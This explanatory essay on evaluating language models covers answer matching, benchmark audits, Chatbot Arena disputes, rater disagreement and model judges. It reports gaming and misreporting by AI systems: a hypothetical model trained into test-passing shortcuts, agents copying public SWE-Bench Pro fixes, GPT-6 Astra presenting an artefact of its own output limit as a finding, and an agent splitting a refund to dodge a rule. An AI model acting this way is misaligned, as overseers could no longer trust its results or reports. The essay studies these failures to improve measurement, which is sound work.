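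Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model sees the question without the options and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the stored one. They compared it with other methods on difficult mathematics problems, whose written answers a program can check. Agreement with the program, corrected for chance, was 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.97 for answer matching, even when the matching model was very small. Most disagreements in multiple choice came from questions where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20% and changed the ranking of models.

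Answer matching brings some judgement back into the marking, but the test is closer to what users ask of a model. It also requires questions with a single answer that is clear without the options, and more than half of the original questions did not qualify. The researchers did not test whether a model could get vague answers wrongly marked as correct.

### One attempt or many

Most published scores come from one attempt at each question, or from an average of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tested whether models get easy questions right every time. They used 544 short-answer questions in 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that made small changes, such as different names or a different layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and a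 model judge compared the replies with stored answers.

For each question, the researchers calculated the probability that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct. If a model was right five times out of six, that probability is 5/15, or one third. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family. A single mistake in the 24 attempts therefore cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

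The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed 16 times in a row, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the result would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and 97.5% of the time when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so most of its errors came from a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

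A 97% score from a single run could mean that a model always fails 3% of the questions, or that it fails every question 3% of the time. A user could learn to avoid the first kind of failure, but not the second. Single-run scores can also make models look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 86% is not an estimate of how models do on everyday questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but that score can't be compared with the 86% because each person had only one attempt and nobody tried the variants.

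Repeated attempts can also show that a model is more capable than its single-run score suggests. Ku had GPT-5 answer each of the 1,037 law school questions five times. The model got about 28 wrong on the first attempt. Taking its most frequent answer to each question corrected 18 of these errors and introduced no new ones, which raised the score from 97.3% to 99.0%. Most of the errors in the first run were therefore on questions that the model usually got right.

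## Goal achievement and rule checks

Stored answers work for questions with short replies, but an agent that has to change a flight or fix code can succeed in more ways than anyone could list in advance. Testers therefore use a program to check the agent's end result, or to check whether its output follows particular rules.

### Checking the result

Outcome scoring is based on the state of things when an agent stops, regardless of how the agent worked. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe task completion as reaching a desired state or meeting the task's criteria. They consider it an essential measure, though it gives little detail about why an agent failed.

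The desired state is often part of a simulation. In tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent can read and change a database through a fixed set of commands. It also has a written policy that, for example, doesn't allow passengers to change flights on basic economy tickets. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required information, such as the amount of a refund.

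The program checks compliance with the policy mainly through the database. If a customer presses for a change that the policy forbids, the database should stay as it was, and the agent fails if it gives in. But the policy also requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything. An agent that skips this step but makes the right change still passes, because the database ends up the same.

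Like Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, tau-bench can require success on every attempt. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this measure, pass^k, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. An airline would care more about pass^4, since four customers with the same request all expect the agent to handle it correctly.

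The usual outcome check for software is a set of unit tests. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The model doesn't have access to the tests, and it gets credit only if they all pass. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these problems that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

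### Checking a rule

Rule checks test the output itself. Jeffrey Zhou, Tianjian Lu and colleagues at Google built IFEval in 2023 from 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. They wanted to avoid human evaluation, which they considered slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and model judges, which might be biased. The benchmark has about 500 prompts, many with several instructions, and the strictest score counts a reply as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. A looser score first removes things like bold markers and a polite opening line, because they can make a program fail a reply that followed the instructions.

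A program might check replies to the instruction "List the side effects of ibuprofen in exactly three bullet points, and include the word 'stomach'" by counting the bullet points and searching for the keyword. It would pass a reply whose three bullet points each consist of the word "stomach", which is useless to anyone who takes ibuprofen, and fail a pharmacist's accurate answer in four bullet points.

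Like the sentence counter in the train example, the program measures only format. In ordinary use, passing the check may be quite a good proxy for helpfulness, since a model that writes exactly three bullet points has usually put something sensible in them. The proxy becomes less reliable when someone rewards the model for passing.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. People now usually quote the idea in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

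A hypothetical example shows how this can happen in training. In 100 attempts at coding problems, a model passes the tests with 40 real solutions and five shortcuts, such as returning the expected value for the only input tested. So 89% of its passes are real solutions. The developer then trains the model, rewarding every pass equally. If shortcuts are easier to learn than solutions, the trained model might produce 45 solutions and 35 shortcuts in another 100 attempts. Its pass rate has risen from 45% to 80%, but it solves only five more problems, and the share of passes that are real solutions has fallen to 56%.

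This can happen without the model intending to cheat, and sometimes the shortcut requires no ability. In some of tau-bench's airline tasks, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. Similarly, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a safety test made up only of requests it should refuse. Mixing in legitimate requests and reporting a separate score for each type solves most of this problem.

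Other shortcuts take some skill, such as looking up the fixes for SWE-bench's issues. An agent with internet access can do this because the projects are open source and their fixes are public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped a successor called SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Better tests would not have caught the copied patches, because the patches worked. Someone had to examine how the agents produced them, which outcome scoring does not measure.

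### Tests that are too strict or too lax

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for designers of agent benchmarks. It covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the scoring correctly reflects success. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found scoring problems in seven. They estimate that such faults can make a score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent might appear twice as good as it is. They then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

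OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific code details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem involves making a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. For example, one patch to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the model saw the description of only one but had to pass the tests for all three.

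The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. That means about 82 problems are faulty, or 16% of the full set, even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. But a test that works well for checking one developer's patch can still reject a correct solution that takes a different approach.

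A model can also pass strict tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation within five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the reversal to July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's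 final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified laxness as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the researchers working with agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Lax tests, memorized solutions and good guesses about what the tests required could all have contributed. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because the benchmark ranks its models, but others can easily confirm faults like the missing function name.

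### Passing the tests and getting the patch accepted

OpenAI audited problems in SWE-bench Verified that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good patches. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, looked mainly at patches that had passed, to see whether the tests accept bad ones.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had an error in its main functionality that the developers' tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch.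 The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, so the agent's work might still have saved time.

Four patches are too few to support firm conclusions, and METR's reviewers didn't maintain the projects. A follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), corrected both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before.

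The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had only stylistic faults, but others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code.

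METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and the size of the gap may have changed since. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

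METR also had the maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue for which the tests had rejected a good patch. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 16%. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since a test that could reject a good patch does so only if a model writes one. Tests probably accept bad patches and reject good ones often enough for both errors to matter. These errors partly cancel out in a model's total score, so the total could be about right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

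### The same model in two setups

An outcome score also depends on the software around the model, which presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and elsewhere gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same setup but lower than its score on the adapted one.

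The adapter OpenAI used for the earlier GPT-6 Astra seems to have preserved the model's reasoning between steps. MindStudio, a software vendor, argues that this is reasonable if the product people use does the same, but that comparisons with older models that didn't have the adapter are unfair.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the opposite approach in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where every model works through the same plain command line with no specialised tools. This treats all models alike, but it may disadvantage models whose developers trained them to use other tools. No setup is neutral, so a score means little unless the tester reports the setup used.

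### Automatic scores and expert grading

Some researchers have concluded that automatic scoring is not enough on its own. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI agents and argued for more "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks". Epoch AI now runs such tests regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how models receive real assignments, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Their work is marked against a rubric that lists what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of those items it meets, and only 100% would mean that it could take over the task.

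In one assignment, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that a report existed, but recognising the finding as an artefact of the output limit took someone who understood the experiment.

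*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, none of which met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

One possible reason is that a combined number hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index overall but three points behind on software engineering. Another is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to score. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

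The 17-point gap may also be partly due to chance. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so two tasks on which one model met every item and the other met none would produce an 18-point gap. The choice of tasks also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering. Expert graders are also inconsistent, as the maintainers' verdicts on the human patches suggest.

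Even expert grading covers only the tasks that testers choose. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, based on Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. But Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out that these projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

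Automatic scores are generally the best guide for a developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's, because both versions are run on the same faulty tests and a program can run thousands of them overnight. The comparison is no longer fair if the developer has trained the new version on similar tests, because the faults then favour it. For a manager deciding whether to use an agent's patches without reading them, the judgments of METR's maintainers deserve more weight. For one who wants research assistance, graded work of the same kind is more useful; Epoch AI's results, for example, are most informative about work at Epoch AI.

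Which ARC-AGI-3 score to use also depends on the question being asked. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one gives better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. That evidence is what matters when the ability is dangerous, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can build an adapter too.

Sometimes people care about compliance with the rule itself. If a company forbids its agent to issue refunds above $500 without approval, a program can measure compliance directly by searching the payment records for such refunds, and it would probably miss fewer violations than an expert reading the conversations. But it wouldn't catch an agent that split a $900 refund into two payments of $450, unless whoever wrote the rule had thought of that.

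## Human ratings and what disagreement between raters means

A program can check whether an agent paid a refund that the rules forbid, but a person has to judge whether the agent refused the customer tactfully. Testers collect such judgements in several formats, and the format can affect the result.

### Scores, choices and votes

On a rating scale, raters give each reply a number, such as four out of five for helpfulness. Scales are quick and show whether a reply is good on its own, but two raters with the same opinion of a reply may give it different numbers. Pairwise choice avoids that problem by having raters pick the better of two replies. It takes more work, since eight replies make 28 pairs, and it doesn't show whether the chosen reply is good, because raters have to pick one even when both are dangerous. In best-worst scaling, raters look at several replies at once and pick the best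 and the worst.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared these three formats and a set of yes-or-no questions on the same eight texts, two from each of four language models. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last in every format. Llama 2 came second in every format except pairwise choice, where Luminous-Base did. Only five people used each format, so this difference may come from the raters rather than the format. Pairwise choice took them 61 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the scale, and some admitted to skimming the texts.

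GPT-4's first place also depended on averaging. The researchers had chosen each model's best and worst text. Both of GPT-4's texts were middling. Other models' best texts often beat them, but those models' worst texts were bad enough to pull their averages below GPT-4's.

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, collects pairwise choices on a much larger scale. A visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

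P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The strengths that best fit this result have a ratio of 64 to 36, or about 1.78. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to points by taking 400 times the base-10 logarithm, which puts A 100 points ahead of B. If B also wins 64% of votes against a third model, C, then A is 1.78², or about 3.16, times as strong as C. The formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if raters have never compared the two directly. With hundreds of models, a computer looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable.

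That prediction about A and C can fail if, for example, C writes better poems than A but worse code. The result then depends on what visitors ask for, which a single strength score can't express. The method also needs a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other, and votes that represent each model fairly.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the votes behind Chatbot Arena's scores did not represent models fairly. They analysed records of about two million votes and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

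Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is probably too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But the researchers object to choosing the best of several noisy scores.

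The size of the effect matters more. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error. In Arena's own simulation, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which would raise a model's predicted share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on Arena's side, objects that these figures depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions.

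In practice, versions of a model do vary. The Decoder reports that Singh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume otherwise, and two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena sees no harm in helping a company find its best version. That is reasonable if the company then releases the version people voted for, but Singh and colleagues found no rule that guaranteed this. They also say that only some companies knew they could test many versions, whereas Arena says its policy was public and open to all. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

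Arena seems to be right that luck alone adds little. Companies can also adapt their models to voters' tastes, which is a harder problem. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how human voters would have responded.

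More direct evidence of what voters like comes from *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 5,000 pairs of replies from the site on 29 properties, such as length, friendliness and errors. GPT-4 Turbo judged every property except length, which was measured by word count. The paper then estimated how often voters would prefer a reply that did better on one property and equally well on the rest. Having fewer severe errors raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 63%. With fewer moderate errors the chance was 52%, and with fewer minor errors it was 49%, so voters either hardly cared about these errors or didn't notice them. They disliked replies that admitted a model's limits. When users had expressed an opinion, voters most favoured replies that agreed with it. When users asked for advice, voters favoured length more than any other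 property except rich information.

These votes date from 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo may have missed some errors. Favoring long replies is a flaw only if the votes are meant to measure something other than users' preferences, such as accuracy. In that case, more votes of the same kind won't correct it.

### Agreement beyond chance

On a voting site, each pair of replies usually gets a single vote, so nobody can tell whether another visitor would have agreed. In a planned study, several raters can judge the same replies. Their raw agreement can mislead, however, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of rater agreement, corrects for this:

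κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 80 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Each accepts 50 | Each accepts 90 |
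|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first rater accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 0 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

If each rater accepts half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Kappa is lower in the second case because the raters agreed only on answers they both accepted. As the bottom row of counts shows, each rater rejected ten answers, but they rejected none in common.

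This matters for rare harms. Suppose two raters check 1,000 replies for dangerous advice and each flags ten, with five in common. They agree on 99% of the replies, but each missed half of what the other flagged. Kappa is 0.49, and it is unstable, because a sixth reply in common would raise it to 0.60. A tester who wants to know whether raters can recognise a rare harm should therefore include many replies likely to contain it and report agreement on the flagged replies separately.

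Even when the raters in a study agree with each other, researchers have to repeat the study to find out whether a new panel would reach the same conclusion. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth in a series of projects in which teams repeat published evaluations. For an earlier round, Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had new raters rank three explanations of a fact-check, one a reference text and two from models, for each of 40 claims. The new ratings differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same main conclusions about the models. This is encouraging, but one successful repetition is weak evidence of how often others would succeed.

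### Mistakes and real differences

A low kappa doesn't reveal why raters disagree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate four causes, adapting a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers. They write a rating as a function of five terms:

rating = *f*(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

Here μ is the meaning that raters in general see in an item, and δ is one rater's stable departure from it. The other terms are the difficulty of the item (β), the rater's general habits (ρ) and momentary slips (σ). The researchers illustrate the causes with invented remarks that two people judge twice for offensiveness:

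| Cause | Remark | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference (δ) | "You're being ridiculous." | One rater always finds it offensive and the other never does. Both stand by their answers. |
| Unclear item (β) | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Neither rater gives the same answer twice. |
| Lasting habit (ρ) | "Whatever you say, boss." | Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps failing to notice it. |
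| Momentary slip (σ) | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Neither considers it offensive, but one marks it so by mistake the first time. |

These cases could have looked the same if each rater had judged each remark only once, so asking again helps to separate them. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If a person's two answers to a yes-or-no question differ 25% of the time because of random slips, two people with identical views and the same rate of slips would also disagree 25% of the time. Only disagreement above that rate is evidence of a difference between them.

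Some of these mistakes are avoidable. Xu and Jurgens list fatigue, vague guidelines and question order among the causes, and note that finer scales produce more disagreement than a choice between two labels. Shorter sessions and clearer instructions should therefore raise agreement without changing anyone's opinion. Disagreement that persists after such changes is more likely to reflect a real difference.

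*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how much disagreement between raters is error. For 500 pairs of sentences, four raters decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Later they reviewed their own and each other's answers. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed answers that the raters who gave them no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they also removed answers that other raters rejected. The second increase is partly automatic, because removing answers that others reject removes disagreement, so the first is better evidence that errors caused a good part of the original disagreement.

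Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that real differences of opinion mattered too. The odds of a mistake were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for clear ones when a mistake meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant giving an answer that the rater later withdrew. Raters who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous pair therefore usually still thought they were right. Four raters are too few to generalise from safely, and the researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the raters' own answers. Still, these raters held stable, differing views on a task that looks like plain logic.

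### Who the raters are

If raters differ in their values, a safety score depends on who they are. Most datasets don't record who the raters were, or have only three to five ratings of each item, too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two collections of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the smaller one, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each judged all 350 conversations, answering questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's judgment counted as "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label.

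The remaining 104 raters still disagreed a great deal. About 60% of their verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse was true.

These experts also define the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a company's policy where the public was giving an opinion. Treating the experts' ratings as correct could therefore overstate how much danger the public misses. Majority voting also hides disagreement. If 45 of the 104 raters called a conversation unsafe, it would get the same label as one that no rater called unsafe.

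The larger collection has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States. A conversation can give raters very little information to judge. In one, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a person says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that the person doesn't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. Someone might find the reply considerate, or might think it could hurt a lonely person.

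*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers opinions about chatbots more generally. Its 1,500 participants include samples that match the census in Britain and in the United States. They discussed controversial and value-laden subjects with language models, and the dataset links each rating to the rater's stated preferences and anonymised profile. Researchers can therefore check whether a particular group dislikes a model that participants rate highly on average. All the participants were English-speaking crowd workers, so even the census-matched samples may differ from their countries' populations in other ways.

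Age, gender and ethnicity don't explain most disagreement, though. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters' moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses how raters' characteristics interact with the wording of a text, and much of the variation seems to come from individuals reacting differently to particular items. A panel with the right proportions of each demographic group may therefore still lack important points of view.

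### Average the ratings or keep them apart

Researchers have traditionally handled disagreement by giving each item one label, usually the majority's, and treating the other ratings as noise. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects that this assumes a single ground truth when several answers may be plausible. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" and argues that researchers should account for this variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. This approach is called perspectivism.

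For example, Chew and colleagues use the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. If three independent raters each have an 80% chance of judging it correctly, their majority is right 90% of the time, so aggregation works well. If the subject is unfamiliar and each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right just 35% of the time. Keeping all the votes instead of only the majority wouldn't make the wrong ones correct, though a split vote might prompt someone to look the claim up.

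Majorities can fail this way in practice. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers labeling whether texts were factually consistent agreed with one another at a rate close to chance. When annotators reconsidered their disagreements, 69.3% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one annotator had found an error that the other had missed. On questions like these, one rater with evidence should outweigh any number of raters without it.

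Suppose 100 people judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" and 30 find it offensive. A majority vote labels it inoffensive. If the tester asks again a month later and nearly all of the 30 give the same answer, the majority label omits a lasting difference in how people react to the remark. "Offensive to 30% of these raters" is more accurate than either "offensive" or "inoffensive". If most of the 30 change their minds, the traditional view that disagreement is noise was right about this item.

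The wording of the question also matters. If the tester had asked whether the remark breaks a written rule against personal insults, a rater who ignored the rule would be making a mistake. The case for perspectivism is therefore stronger when a question asks for people's own reactions than when a fact or a rule settles the answer.

A developer still has to decide whether a chatbot may use the remark. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that makes this decision explicit. The developer specifies a jury, for example 12 people including four women under 30. The system draws raters who fit that description, and a model trained on each rater's past labels predicts how they would judge the new item. The system repeats this with many juries, averages the predictions within each, and reports the median of those averages. The developer can then see whether a different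 jury would reach a different verdict. But someone has to allocate the seats, which is one form of the wider problem of combining conflicting values into one standard.

The method also depends on predicting individuals' answers accurately, which is difficult. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports on a competition to predict how particular raters had labelled texts. For irony in social media posts, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Examples of a rater's earlier answers helped the winning system considerably, but demographic information made almost no difference. Some smaller models did improve when given raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so predictions for new raters would probably be worse.

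Models that try to represent everyone may make the largest errors for the raters whom a majority vote already ignores. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for raters who tended to disagree with others. Predictions were not significantly better for people who had given more ratings. Some of the raters who disagreed may have been careless. Random answers are both unusual and hard to predict, so the result doesn't prove that sincere minority views are harder to learn.

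*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is while allowing groups to have different correct answers, so it can discount spam without erasing a consistent difference between, say, older and younger raters. However, a person who sincerely disagrees with their own group can still look unreliable. If much of the disagreement is between individuals rather than groups, there could be many such people. When a decision affects a small minority, it is therefore safer to ask its members and check that they stand by their answers than to predict what they would say.

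## AI models as judges and scoring with rubrics

*Jury Learning* tries to predict how particular people would label an item. Most developers use the simpler method of asking a language model for its own verdict. A company that wants to compare ten versions of a chatbot on 5,000 open-ended requests needs 50,000 verdicts, far more than a panel of raters could produce in a week.

### How a model judge works

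The tester writes a prompt that contains the user's request, the reply and instructions for judging it. For the travel assistant, the tester might ask for a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the user could catch the train without asking anything else. The judge writes a score, often with reasons, and a script extracts the number. To compare two replies, the tester includes both in the prompt and asks which is better.

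Judging is much easier with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the reply says "half of them", the judge only has to decide whether they mean the same thing, as in answer matching. Creative writing has no reference answer, so the *OpenCompass* platform has the judge compare each reply with one from a leading commercial model, on qualities such as relevance, fluency and logic. Using a different comparison model could change every score.

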